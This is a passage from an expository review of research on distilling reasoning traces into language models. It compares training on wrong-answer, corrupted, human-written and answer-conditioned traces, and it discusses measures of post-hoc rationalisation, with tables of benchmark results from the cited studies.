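The human solutions were the ones published with each task. For the other two sets, Gemma-2-27B-IT, a 27-billion-parameter Google model, wrote 64 solutions to each training problem, and an automatic checker sorted them by whether the final answer was right. Chandra and colleagues randomly picked one right-answer trace and one wrong-answer trace per problem, where the model had produced them. This gave 5,809 right-answer and 6,076 wrong-answer traces for MATH, alongside 7,500 human solutions. On GSM8K, Gemma made so few mistakes that only 594 problems had a wrong-answer trace, so the researchers cut the other two sets to 594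 as well. Each MBPP set had 354 programs, and the wrong ones compiled but failed at least one test. There were 7,131 traces of each kind for Countdown, which has no human solutions.

The students were base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. The table gives the best accuracy, in percent, that each student reached during training. The "untrained" column gives the better of two scores from before training, one with no examples in the prompt and one with four.

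| Task | Student | Untrained | Human solutions | Wrong-answer traces | Right-answer traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma 2B | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH | Llama 8B | 19 | 19 | 23 | 22 |
| MATH | Gemma 9B | – | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| MATH | Qwen 1.5B | 53 | 56 | 53 | 52 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 2B | 25 | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K | Llama 8B | 39 | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| GSM8K | Qwen 1.5B | 69 | 70 | 69 | 70 |
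| MBPP | Gemma 2B | – | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| MBPP | Llama 8B | – | 40 | 43 | 49 |
| MBPP | Qwen 1.5B | – | 28 | 45 | 47 |
| Countdown | Gemma 2B | 6 | – | 16 | 36 |
| Countdown | Llama 8B | 16 | – | 21 | 38 |
| Countdown | Qwen 1.5B | 9 | – | 18 | 34 |

In eight of the ten rows with human solutions, the student did better after training on wrong-answer traces than on human solutions. The exceptions are the two mathematics rows for Qwen, which was already strong in mathematics before training. None of the eight model-written sets that Chandra and colleagues tried on Qwen for MATH beat the human-written set.

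One proposed explanation is that the model-written traces are closer than the human solutions to what the student would already write. At the start of training on MATH, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma student had a loss of 0.86 on the human solutions, 0.57 on the traces with right answers and 0.58 on those with wrong answers. The other explanation is that a trace with a wrong answer may still consist mostly of valid steps.

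### Why the human solutions taught so little

The human solutions barely improved the Gemma and Llama students in mathematics. In three of the four rows where a comparison is possible, the student's best score after training on them equals its score with four worked examples in the prompt. So the wrong-answer traces were compared with a training set that had almost no effect and was therefore easy to outperform.

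The human and model solutions differ in more than closeness, since the human solutions are also terser. Going by the examples in the published prompts, a human GSM8K solution is two or three short sentences with calculator notes such as "<<2/2=1>>" in them, while the model writes out each step. A student trained on the human solutions might do badly because those solutions leave out intermediate results, as in the parity experiments.

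Some of the gain from the model's traces must also come from something other than learning mathematics. Llama trained at a low learning rate on 594 GSM8K examples, in batches of 256 for ten passes. That is only about two dozen updates, but its accuracy rose from 39% to 59%. So few small updates can hardly have taught an 8-billion-parameter model grade-school arithmetic. They more likely taught it a way of setting out a solution that let it use what it already knew. Before training, it scored only 4% with no examples in the prompt, which also suggests that it was failing at the form of the task.

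Reporting the best score from a training run favors training sets whose scores fluctuate. On MATH, Llama's best score was higher with the wrong-answer traces than with the human solutions, but its average score over training was lower, at 15% against 17%. The result for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma student is more reliable. Chandra and colleagues repeated its MATH runs with five random seeds and got averages of 16.2% for human solutions, 18.3% for wrong-answer traces and 22.3% for right-answer traces, with standard deviations below one point. Wrong-answer traces also scored higher than human solutions across six combinations of batch size and learning rate.

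Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrased the human solutions, keeping the same logical steps, to isolate the effect of wording. This changes the solutions less than having a model add missing steps, as other researchers have done. With the paraphrases, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma student rose from 17% to 20% on MATH, and the 9-billion one rose from 30% to 37%, three points above its score with right-answer traces. On MBPP, paraphrased programs raised the three students' scores by 5 to 18 points, nearly as much as the model's own correct programs did. The best training set for the 9-billion student was therefore both correct and in a model's wording.

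It is less clear that the paraphrases worked because they were closer to the student. Their perplexity under the base model was 3.873, against 3.996 for the originals, a difference of only 0.03 nats per token. The starting losses of the human solutions and the right-answer traces differ by 0.29 nats, about nine times as much. The comparison is rough because the two measures don't share a scale (a loss of 0.86 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.4), but such a small drop in average surprisal seems unlikely to account for a gain of seven points. Perhaps the drop was concentrated in a few important tokens. Format may also have contributed. In the published example, the paraphrase ends with the "Final Answer" line specified in the prompt, and the human original does not.

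The results of training a student on its own traces are also hard to explain by closeness alone. Chandra and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma student on solutions it had written itself, which are as close to it as text can be. Its best MATH score was 19% with its own right-answer traces and 15% with its own wrong-answer traces, each four points lower than with the corresponding traces from the larger model.

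### Where correctness made the difference

On Countdown, training on right-answer traces beat training on wrong-answer ones by 16 to 20 points, by far the largest effect of correctness in these experiments. Unlike in the other mathematics tasks, the answer in Countdown is the whole equation, so a student cannot reach it through faulty working that happens to give the right number. In one problem, the numbers are 50, 42, 63 and 86 and the target is 57. The right-answer trace ends with (86 − 50) + 63 − 42. The wrong-answer trace ends with 86 − 42 + 50 − 63, which is 31, and presents it as the solution. A student that imitates the wrong-answer trace learns to stop searching before it has found a solution.

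In ordinary mathematics, the final answer is a much poorer guide to whether the steps are valid. One MATH problem asks how many programs of four courses a student can choose from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, if the program must include English and at least one mathematics course. There are three programs with both mathematics courses, three with only Algebra and three with only Geometry. The right-answer trace counted the three programs with both courses three times, left out the others and got 9. The wrong-answer trace divided the cases properly but counted six ways to choose two courses out of three, instead of three, and got 15. An answer filter keeps the first trace and discards the second, although the second is much closer to a valid solution.

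Chandra and colleagues read ten traces with correct answers from each of two teacher models, Gemma and Qwen, and judged the reasoning wrong in four of Gemma's and two of Qwen's. They also read ten traces with wrong answers from each teacher and found only minor problems in six of Gemma's and seven of Qwen's. The samples are too small for reliable rates, since four out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

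The researchers also tested solutions whose steps were not mostly valid. They told Gemma-2-27B-IT to use invented formulas and bad reasoning in every step. One problem was to find how many lemons 4 gallons of lemonade take if 32 gallons take 24. The flawed solution multiplies by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of 4, and gets 9.26 instead of 3. The researchers mixed these flawed solutions with ones that reached the right answer, in different proportions, and trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma student on each mixture.

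| Training set | MATH accuracy (%) | Difference from human solutions | Starting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 17 | – | 0.86 |
| Right-answer traces | 23 | +6 | 0.57 |
| Wrong-answer traces | 19 | +2 | 0.58 |
| 25% wholly flawed | 18 | +1 | 0.55 |
| 50% wholly flawed | 14 | −3 | 0.59 |
| 75% wholly flawed | 12 | −5 | 0.58 |
| 100% wholly flawed | 8 | −9 | 0.59 |

The wholly flawed traces were almost exactly as familiar to the student as the good ones, yet training on them lowered its score below the 12% it had achieved before training without examples in the prompt. Familiarity alone is therefore not enough to make traces useful for training. The most informative comparison is between the ordinary wrong-answer traces and the wholly flawed ones. Every final answer is wrong in both sets and the starting losses are nearly equal, but the scores differ by 11 points, so the difference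 must come from the steps. This difference probably overstates the effect of ordinary bad reasoning, since few models would invent formulas throughout a solution unless told to.

### A larger test of wrong answers

Chandra and colleagues had a modest number of traces, and their right-answer and wrong-answer sets did not always cover the same problems. Yu, Liang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026). They had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, which gave 22,222 right-answer and 25,778 wrong-answer traces. They then trained four student models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on each set. Across five mathematics tests and two versions of the training loss, the students trained on wrong-answer traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right-answer traces, and 94.7% of their gain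 over the untrained models. The pattern also held with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma teacher and with traces on science questions.

Under the ordinary loss, the three Qwen students each kept at least 94% of the gain, but Llama-3.1-8B, which comes from a different family from the teacher, kept only 79%. The wrong-answer set was 16% larger and presumably had a greater share of hard problems, since a model gets more of its attempts wrong on those. Either the extra size or the harder problems could have made up for some of the harm from the errors.

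A student model trained on wrong answers did not seem to memorise them. Yu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter student model on only wrong answers, then tested it on the same problems, and its accuracy rose from 13.1% to 34.6%. Memorising the wrong answers would have lowered its accuracy on these problems. Training on right answers instead raised accuracy to 36.4%.

With right-answer traces, the same student's average accuracy on the five tests rose from 19.1% to 42.8%, while its pass@16, the share of problems it solves at least once in 16 attempts, rose only from 62.8% to 69.6%. It could already solve most of these problems occasionally before training, and afterwards it solved them more reliably. Larger students also gained about as much from training on problems they could already solve nearly every time as from training on a random selection. This may be why wrong answers did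 so little harm here and so much on Countdown. A trace with a slip in it can still teach a student to use an existing skill more consistently, but is less suitable when the student has to learn the skill from the trace itself.

Yu and colleagues limit their conclusion to local errors. Their wrong-answer traces came from a competent model and were often nearly right. In their example, the trace uses the fact that the terms of a long product cancel, but starts the product at the second term instead of the first and gets 503/2 instead of 502.

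Yu and colleagues also tested a change to the training loss that bears on the human solutions. Minimising −p instead of −ln p, where p is the probability the student gives a token, multiplies each token's effect on training by p, so the unlikely tokens that dominate ordinary training have little influence. They tried both losses on short solutions from a public collection called NuminaMath-CoT and on the right-answer traces from Qwen3-4B. With the ordinary loss, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 22.8% after the short solutions and 42.8% after the traces. With the other loss, it scored 37.4% and 44.1%. The gap shrank by two thirds, which suggests that many of the unlikely tokens were doing harm. However, the student made only one pass through the short solutions and three through the traces, so part of the original gap may have another cause. On long traces with much backtracking, averaging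 about 9,000 tokens, the change of loss lowered the score from 45.6% to 40.5%, so the unlikely tokens there evidently included steps that the student needed.

### Changing the content and changing the order

Traces with wrong answers contain whatever errors happened to occur. To control which errors a trace contained, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) altered correct traces in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They started with 4,618 long correct traces by QwQ-32B-Preview and used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the student. The student averaged 56.7% on four mathematics tests before training, 66.3% after training on the unaltered traces, and 63.1% after training on the same number of traces with wrong answers.

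Some of their alterations changed only the content of steps, by replacing digits at random or deleting sentences containing words such as "wait" and "but". Others changed the sequence of whole steps, by shuffling them, deleting them or replacing them with steps from solutions to other problems. The table gives the student's average score, with the share of digits, sentences or steps affected in brackets.

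| Alteration | Lightest | Heavier | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random digits | 64.5 (20%) | 62.0 (70%) | 2.7 |
| Keyword sentences deleted | 62.3 (20%) | 65.9 (50%) | 63.0 |
| Steps shuffled | 62.3 (33%) | 57.2 (67%) | 56.1 |
| Steps deleted | 62.3 (33%) | 53.5 (67%) | 49.5 |
| Steps from other problems | 63.7 (33%) | 52.0 (67%) | 44.5 |

Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters but the content of its steps hardly does. The table supports the first claim. Steps taken from correct solutions to other problems are as valid as any, but a student model trained only on such steps scored 12 points lower than before training. Checking each step separately would not have ruled out this training set.

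The second half is too strong, because the lowest score in the table comes from a change of content. Arithmetic may explain why the student tolerated 70% random digits but not 100%. A random replacement matches the original digit one time in ten, so with 70% replaced, the original still appears 37% of the time and each other digit only 7% of the time. A student that learns the most common digit at each point therefore still learns the right one. With every digit replaced, all ten are equally common, so the student can't learn which is right. The same reasoning could explain why wrong-answer traces do so little harm. If different traces go wrong in different places, each error is rare while the valid steps recur across traces. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), cited by Chandra and colleagues, likewise found that models tolerate many isolated mistakes in their training data but few that spoil all the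 later steps.

In the row for deleted steps, complete deletion removes the long exploratory part of QwQ's output and keeps only the tidy solution that follows. These solutions all have correct answers, so they would pass the answer filter. After training on them, the student averaged 49.5%, below its score before training and nearly 14 points below its score after training on long wrong-answer traces from the same teacher. The averages include the small AIME and AMC tests, but the gap on the 500-problem MATH test was also more than nine points. Students trained on the tidy solutions also wrote much shorter answers, which may be a large part of why they did worse.

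### False steps before a right answer

A trace that ends in a wrong answer also has at least one wrong step. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, separated the two by putting false steps before right answers. A filter that checks only the answer always accepts such traces. The questions were about a supplied text, and a short program generated the traces. Correct traces named the type of question and quoted the relevant fact, while false ones named the wrong type and quoted an irrelevant fact.

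Neither true nor false traces were consistently better for training. In seven comparisons across three data sets and three students, true traces gave the higher accuracy four times and false traces three times. On questions about overlapping events, a Qwen student with 1.7 billion parameters scored 63.9% after training on false traces and 52.9% after training on true ones. On questions from users of the Bing search engine, the same student scored 20.3% with false traces and 26.3% with true ones. One student trained on false traces was asked where a man was working while he was also employed at a certain university. It cited a post at an air force college from years earlier, but then gave the right employer.

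Training on true traces did not make the students' own traces reliable either. On a set of simple reading puzzles, students trained this way answered 94% of the questions correctly, but on about 72% of the questions they gave a right answer after a wrong trace. Bhambri and colleagues also report a statistical test that found no significant link between the correctness of a trace and that of the answer. They take this as proof that the two are independent, but failing to find a link does not prove that there is none. They also ran the test only on students trained with false traces, whose training data showed no link between the two.

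These tasks did not need a trace. In five of the seven comparisons, the student did better when it trained on bare answers than on true traces. A student that can find the answer directly from the text can learn to write a trace without relying on it, so the small effect of false steps here is weak evidence about their effect on problems that the student can solve only by working through them.

*Beyond Semantics* (2026) is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because its traces did help. Its students were transformers trained from scratch to solve mazes, and they did considerably better when trained on a search algorithm's traces as well as the solutions than on solutions alone. But students given traces from unrelated mazes did about as well as those given the right traces, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. By contrast, steps from other problems harmed the 32-billion-parameter Qwen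 student. Unlike the untrained transformers, the Qwen student could already reason in connected steps, and training on disconnected ones may have damaged that ability.

### Dropping the answer check, or checking the steps

These experiments suggest that a developer could stop discarding traces with wrong answers, or could filter traces by their steps instead of their answers.

In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) taught a reasoning model to write shorter solutions. They trained it on all 1,000 of their traces, and separately on only the 421 with correct answers. The model scored 50.0% on the AIME 2025 math competition when trained on the full set and 43.3% when trained on the filtered one. On HMMT 2025, another math competition, the scores were 53.3% and 33.3%. They conclude that the reasoning process can matter more than whether the final answer is correct.

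The filtered set was less than half the size, so the student also had less to learn from. Fan and colleagues did not train on 421 randomly chosen traces, which would have shown whether size mattered. A different student did nearly as well when trained on random subsets of 200 to 800 problems as on the full 1,000, so size may not be the main reason. The filter also removed most of the very long traces, and probably the hardest problems with them. Losing those problems would be a real drawback of filtering by answer, but a developer could avoid it by sampling attempts at each hard problem until one succeeds. The evidence is weak in any case, because each competition has 30 problems and the gaps are two problems and six. Fan and colleagues' student had scored 73.3% on AIME before either kind of training.

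Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, tried the second change. Their method, CaSE, has a language model rate each step for relevance (whether it addresses the problem) and coherence (whether it follows from the earlier steps). A trace loses both properties when steps from other problems replace its own. The rater sees only the problem and the steps so far, so it can't judge a step by what comes after it.

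Mathematics teachers first labeled solutions by hand. Among GSM8K solutions with at least one invalid step, 52% of those in which every step was relevant and coherent reached the right answer, compared with 24% of the rest. These figures come from only about 50 solutions, but they fit the idea that a solution can contain an invalid step and still reach the right answer if its steps stay relevant and coherent.

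Do and colleagues then used CaSE to choose training data. From 159,000 traces by Google's Gemini, they picked 1,000 in which every step passed, and compared them with s1K, a set of 1,000 that other researchers had chosen from the same pool for difficulty, diversity and quality. The CaSE selection raised accuracy from 16.7% to 18.9% for a student with 4 billion parameters, from 18.9% to 24.4% for one with 8 billion, and from 30.0% to 36.7% for one with 32 billion. These scores are all multiples of one-ninetieth, as they would be for a 30-problem test run three times, so the smallest gain may be only two more right answers out of ninety. The comparison also didn't include a set chosen by answer alone, so we can't tell from it whether checking steps is better than checking answers. CaSE also rates a trace the same for every student, whereas selection by surprisal depends on which student is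 being trained.

*LogicTrack* (2026) describes a training set that includes a problem only if its final answer is correct and every step on the path to it passes a formal check. Some traces also contain a deliberate wrong step, followed by a special token that marks backtracking and then the verified continuation, so that the student model learns to abandon a bad step without outside help. These errors are local and labelled, but a filter that required every line to be valid would reject the traces containing them.

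## Correct solutions written with the answer in view

If a model never solves a problem, filtering for correct answers leaves no traces to train on for that problem. A common fix is to put the known answer in the prompt and ask the model for a trace that reaches it. These traces pass the filter almost automatically, because the model only has to end with the answer it was given.

Zelikman and colleagues used this fix as the hint step of their training loop. In multiple-choice questions, they marked the right option, then deleted the mark before fine-tuning so that the training example looked as if the model had found the answer unaided. Besides the gain on CommonsenseQA, hints sped up learning in arithmetic. Accuracy on two-digit addition rose from under 1% to 32% after one round of training with hints. Without hints, the model made little progress on longer numbers until it could add shorter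 ones. On GSM8K, hints added only 0.6 points, and hinted traces covered 0.5% of the training problems.

They also found that when they left some hints in the training examples, the model learned that the right answer always matched the hint, regardless of the reasoning in the trace. One question asked where Billy might have been while he waited for his wife to arrive from France. The reasoning in the trace supported the airport, but the trace ended with the marked answer, "train station", so a filter that checks only the answer accepts it.

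### One change to the prompt

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, isolated the effect of this fix. They used Qwen3-8B to generate the reasoning traces and then trained the same model on them. One prompt contained only the problem, while the other also contained the answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. For each of the 935 mathematics problems on which both prompts produced a correct trace, they kept one correct trace from each prompt. They then trained one copy of the model on the answer-blind traces and another on the answer-conditioned ones, using the same settings and giving each only the problem as input.

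The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs. The penalties come from unrounded scores.

| Test | Answer-conditioned | Answer-blind | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 90.5 | 95.4 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (school competitions) | 78.9 | 95.1 | 16.2 |
| – level 1 (easiest) | 95.3 | 95.3 | 0.0 |
| – level 2 | 84.1 | 98.1 | 14.1 |
| – level 3 | 83.5 | 98.4 | 14.9 |
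| – level 4 | 74.2 | 95.6 | 21.4 |
| – level 5 (hardest) | 70.9 | 89.8 | 18.9 |
| Minerva (graduate science) | 38.5 | 48.7 | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 44.4 | 71.7 | 27.2 |

The untrained model scored 95.2% on MATH-500, so training on its own blind traces changed nothing, as expected, since it was already likely to write such text. The 16.2-point gap therefore comes almost entirely from harm done by the traces written with the answer in view. When Yu, Liang and colleagues trained Qwen students on traces with wrong answers, the students kept at least 94% of the gain from right-answer traces. The two experiments used different models and problems, but it's striking that correct traces did serious harm when wrong ones did so little.

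The penalty generally grows with difficulty, but it is slightly smaller at level 5 than at level 4, and smaller on Minerva than on MATH-500. The AIME result comes from only 60 problems, but the penalty there was between 26 and 29 points in all three runs.

### How the answer gets into the trace

When the prompt includes the answer, the model samples from P(trace | question, answer) instead of P(trace | question). This changes the probabilities from the first token onward, and can produce traces that the model would almost never write from the question alone. An answer filter also selects for the answer, but it can only remove traces, so the model could have written each remaining one without seeing the answer.

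Fine-tuning then pairs these traces with the bare question. Suppose an early line reads "the answer should be 36". The model might give "36" a probability of 0.9 with the answer in the prompt, but only 0.02 without it. The token's surprisal is then 0.1 nats when the model writes it and 3.9 nats in training, so training strongly raises its probability. The student learns to state an answer before working one out. The rest of the trace can depend on that answer, because teacher forcing always supplies the correct one during training. In use, the student has to guess the answer, and it has learned to write reasoning that supports whatever it guessed.

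Lee and colleagues measured this with the answer-first rate, the share of traces in which the right answer appears within the first 20% of the reasoning. The rate was 26.6% for the blind traces and 47.4% for the answer-conditioned ones. The blind rate is probably this high because many answers are small numbers that turn up early by coincidence. The answer first appeared 30% of the way through the median answer-conditioned trace and 59% of the way through the median blind trace.

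The students learned to state their answers early. On MATH-500, with no answer in the prompt, the student trained on answer-conditioned traces stated its final answer early in 48.7% of its solutions, compared with 36.5% for the other student. The first student did this in 74% of its wrong solutions and 45% of its correct ones. This is consistent with it often guessing first and then justifying the guess, although its wrong solutions also came from harder problems.

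Lee and colleagues tested whether the early statements caused the harm by dividing the 935 answer-conditioned traces into 438 that stated the answer early and 497 that did not. In their main run, the student trained on the early-answer traces scored 64.2% on MATH-500, and the student trained on the others scored 86.2%. Because the two groups covered different problems, the researchers also trained a student on the blind traces for each group's problems, and these scored 94.0% and 94.8%. The choice of problems therefore explains 0.8 points of the 22-point gap, which leaves a difference-in-differences of 21.2 points. The average over three runs was 16.9. The student trained on the later-answering traces still scored 8.6 points below the one trained on blind traces for the same problems, so early statements account for most of the damage but not all of it.

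In the last test, the researchers deleted the one line that first stated the answer from each of the 438 early traces, typically about 1.4% of the text. A student trained on the edited traces scored 88.8%, recovering 24.6 of the 29.8 points lost, or 83%. This was one training run, and scores with the unedited traces ranged from 64.2% to 71.8% across runs. Measured from 71.8%, the deletion still recovers 77% of the loss.

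### Length, unfinished answers and instructions

The penalty isn't explained by the answer-conditioned traces being shorter, with a median of about 18,200 characters against 24,700 for the blind ones. Lee and colleagues cut each blind trace to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart, kept the right answer at the end and trained a student on the result. The student scored 95.0%. This is a little surprising, because many of the shortened traces must have lost part of their derivation.

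Although the answer-conditioned traces were shorter, the student trained on them wrote solutions about 29% longer than the other student's. It gave no answer within the limit of 32,768 tokens on 7.4% of the problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student. Failing to finish can explain at most about half of the penalty, since the student was still 9.5 points behind on problems where both gave an answer.

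Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found an even larger gap when they put a whole worked solution in the prompt. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek student on 800 of its own correct traces written without help, and separately on 800 written with a solution in view. It scored 90.9% on MATH-500 and 51.0% on AIME 2024 after training on the unguided traces, compared with 65.5% and 20.2% after training on the guided ones. The guided traces averaged about 2,000 tokens and the unguided ones about 12,000. The study did not control for length, so some of this gap may come from training on short text.

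Kim, Luo and colleagues attribute the harm to a loss of expressed doubt. In a sample of 100 problems, the model used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" about 183 times per unguided response and 9 times per guided one. The guided responses were shorter, but they also used these words less often, about 5 times per thousand tokens instead of 14. Penalising the words during reinforcement learning lowered accuracy, though by less than training the model to match its own solution-guided predictions did. A writer who knows the answer has little reason to express doubt, so this explanation is compatible with the one based on early answers.

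The wording of the request turned out to matter more than the presence of the answer. Lee and colleagues kept the answer in the prompt and varied the instruction:

| Instruction, with the answer in the prompt | MATH-500 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning that arrives at the answer | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Derive from scratch, reveal the answer only at the end | 90.7 | 4.3 |
| Neutral, labelled "final-check" | 93.7 | 1.3 |
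| Neutral, labelled "out-of-band" | 94.3 | 0.7 |

They conclude that visibility alone lowers the score by about a point. The drop may be slightly larger, because they trained the two neutral versions with a different memory-saving technique. A blind student trained with that technique scored 96.2% in a single run, which makes the two penalties 2.5 and 1.9 points.

### Other models and other tasks

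Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven more models, each trained on its own traces. The penalty varied widely between models. The table gives MATH-500 scores and the penalty, and its last column shows how many percentage points a model's answer-first rate rises when the answer is in its prompt.

| Model | Untrained | Blind | Conditioned | Penalty | Rise in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
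| Qwen3-4B | 96.0 | 94.0 | 64.8 | 29.2 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.6 | 89.6 | 59.8 | 29.8 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.2 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 | 20.8 |
| Nemotron-8B | 95.4 | 92.2 | 74.6 | 17.6 | 17.9 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 94.4 | 94.8 | 82.6 | 12.2 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 79.6 | 89.7 | 82.4 | 7.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 88.2 | 92.2 | 83.4 | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 77.8 | 65.8 | 64.6 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

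The correlation between the last two columns is 0.96. A developer can measure the rise from a small sample of traces before training anything, and Lee and colleagues used it to predict the penalty for four of the models in advance. Their predictions were 0.2 to 5.4 points too low, within their error band of about 9 points. But the correlation rests on only eight models, and six of the rows are single training runs. The researchers also left out a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, which had the largest rise, because both of its students broke down and scored under 5%.

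Answer-conditioned traces did not hurt every student. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek student gained about three points from them, compared with about ten from blind traces. The DeepSeek-Llama student lost 12 points even with blind traces, which were correct and which it had written itself without a hint.

The harm can also occur when a model trains on another model's traces. When Nemotron and GLM wrote the traces for Qwen3-8B, the penalties were 14.8 and 10.2 points. When Qwen3-8B wrote them for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, the penalty averaged 6.9 points, but the three runs gave 16.8, 4.0 and −0.2, so that average is very uncertain.

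Developers usually add hinted traces only for problems that the model failed, as Zelikman and colleagues did. Lee and colleagues imitated this by adding such traces to a set of blind ones, so that 46% of the data was hinted. Qwen3-8B scored 91.2% on MATH-500 with the additions and 95.2% without them, again in one run. If the harm were proportional to the share of hinted traces, the loss would have been about 7.4 points instead of 4.0. The student may have learned something from the added problems that offset part of the harm.

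For programming, the researchers put a reference solution in the prompt and kept only programs that passed their tests. The student's pass rate on MBPP+, a version of the Python exercises with stricter tests, was 58.8% after training on these traces and 68.3% after training on blind ones. Blind traces gave the higher score in all three runs, and controlling for length again barely changed that score. The gap on a second programming test, HumanEval+, was about as large but less statistically certain.

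The answer-conditioned students showed no clear penalty on multiple-choice tests. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the blind students scored 54.8% and the answer-conditioned students 54.0%. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, they scored 37.6% and 40.2%. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that choosing an option takes little derivation. These students had trained on mathematics, so the result doesn't show whether answer-conditioned traces for multiple-choice questions are safe to train on.

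There is also some reason to doubt how much reasoning the test required. The untrained Qwen3-8B scored 41.9% on GPQA-Diamond here, but 58.1% in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In that paper, training on answer-conditioned traces lowered the score to 49.5%, though there was no blind-trained student for comparison.

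Answer-conditioned traces seem safer when the student will have the facts it needs in front of it, because they can still point to passages it will be able to read. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, trained Qwen3-8B on questions that require combining facts from several supplied passages. The model got 42.6% of new questions exactly right when trained only on its own correct traces, and 51.0% when trained with a version of Zelikman and colleagues' method that included hints. The gain may instead come from the questions the student had failed, which only the hinted set covered. Training on bare answers gave a higher score than either method, 56.2%, but a lower one than both on questions from a different collection.

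### Is this a matter of distance?

These experiments rule out a simple version of the argument from closeness, that a student can learn from a trace because the student wrote it. The student wrote the answer-conditioned traces itself, but they were still off-policy because its prompt included the answer, which it would not have later.

"Distance" is a poor description of such a trace as a whole. The line whose removal recovered most of the loss made up about 1.4% of the text. Even if every token in that line had a surprisal three nats higher than the rest of the trace, the average would rise by only 0.04 nats. That is about a seventh of the difference between human and model-written solutions in Chandra and colleagues' experiments, so a filter based on average surprisal could easily miss such a trace.

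In mathematics the question determines the answer, so the student has the information in principle and lacks only the computation. A student that could go from the question to the answer in one step would lose nothing by stating the answer first, which may be why level 1 problems showed no penalty. Stating the answer in the opening lines is an extreme case of a skipped step, much like the bare parity answers that gradient training can't learn from.

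But surprisal alone can't separate such a step from one that uses a method new to the student, which it could learn. What sets the first kind apart is dependence on the answer, and one can measure that by how much more probable the step becomes when the answer is in the prompt:

dependence = ln P(step | question, answer, earlier steps) − ln P(step | question, earlier steps)

This measure is 3.8 nats for the "36" in the example above. It is imperfect because a good idea also becomes more likely when the writer knows the answer.

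### Measuring rationalisation

Peng and colleagues measured rationalisation in three ways, one of them close to this formula. They worked with chat queries, so the "answer" was a whole written response. Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the trace, with rarer words counting for more. Trajectory anchoring compares the model's uncertainty about the next token with and without the answer:

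trajectory anchoring = average of [H(next token | question, trace so far) − H(next token | question, answer, trace so far)]

Here H is entropy, the model's expected surprisal. The third measure, probabilistic anchoring, is the fraction by which the answer's surprisal falls when the model is given the trace. A sound derivation also makes its answer predictable, so a high score is suspicious only if it is higher than for blind traces.

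An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to reveal the answer until the end. Peng and colleagues scale each measure so that traces written without seeing the answer score about 0 and those from a typical method that shows the answer score about 50. With Qwen3-4B, the instruction lowered lexical anchoring from 41.9 to 40.2 but raised trajectory anchoring from 47.5 to 52.5. They compare this to people who are told not to think of a white bear and can't stop. The evidence for that comparison is thin, because trajectory anchoring rose only from 49.6 to 50.8 with Qwen3-8B, and an earlier measure, which they have since dropped, showed no reliable increase. It is safer to conclude that the instruction hid the answer slightly better but did not make the traces depend on it less.

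This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' result, since their instruction to derive first and reveal the answer at the end removed nearly three quarters of the penalty. But Lee and colleagues asked for a derivation from scratch, while Peng and colleagues mainly told the model to conceal something. The baselines and material also differed, and many chat queries don't have a derivation to find as a mathematics problem does.

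In Peng and colleagues' own remedy, the model first writes a skeleton of labelled steps, such as "plan", "infer" and "backtrack", with a short description of each step's purpose but no results. It then writes the full trace from the skeleton, with the answer still in its prompt. This method reduced trajectory anchoring to 33.3 and also lowered the other two measures.

Qwen3-8B's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics test fell sharply after training on the traces. It was 70.0% before training, 33.3% after training on ordinary answer-conditioned traces, 40.0% with skeletons, and 44.2% when the skeletons came from a teacher fine-tuned to write them. One can't attribute the whole drop to rationalisation, because the 100,000 training queries contained little competition mathematics and no student trained on blind traces for the same queries took the AIME test. Peng and colleagues did make that comparison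 on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended chat. Students trained on 16,000 examples scored 45.2 with blind traces, only slightly lower with answer-conditioned ones (44.0), and 48.2 with skeletons.

Another approach is to change the writer's goal. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025), the teacher's prompt deliberately includes the solution, and the teacher's reward depends on how well a student model understands the explanation. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that what the model is asked to do matters more than whether the answer is present. Methods that expand experts' solutions, such as DAIL, also need a remedy for rationalisation, because the rewriting model starts from a finished solution.

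### PURE: filtering out the shortcuts

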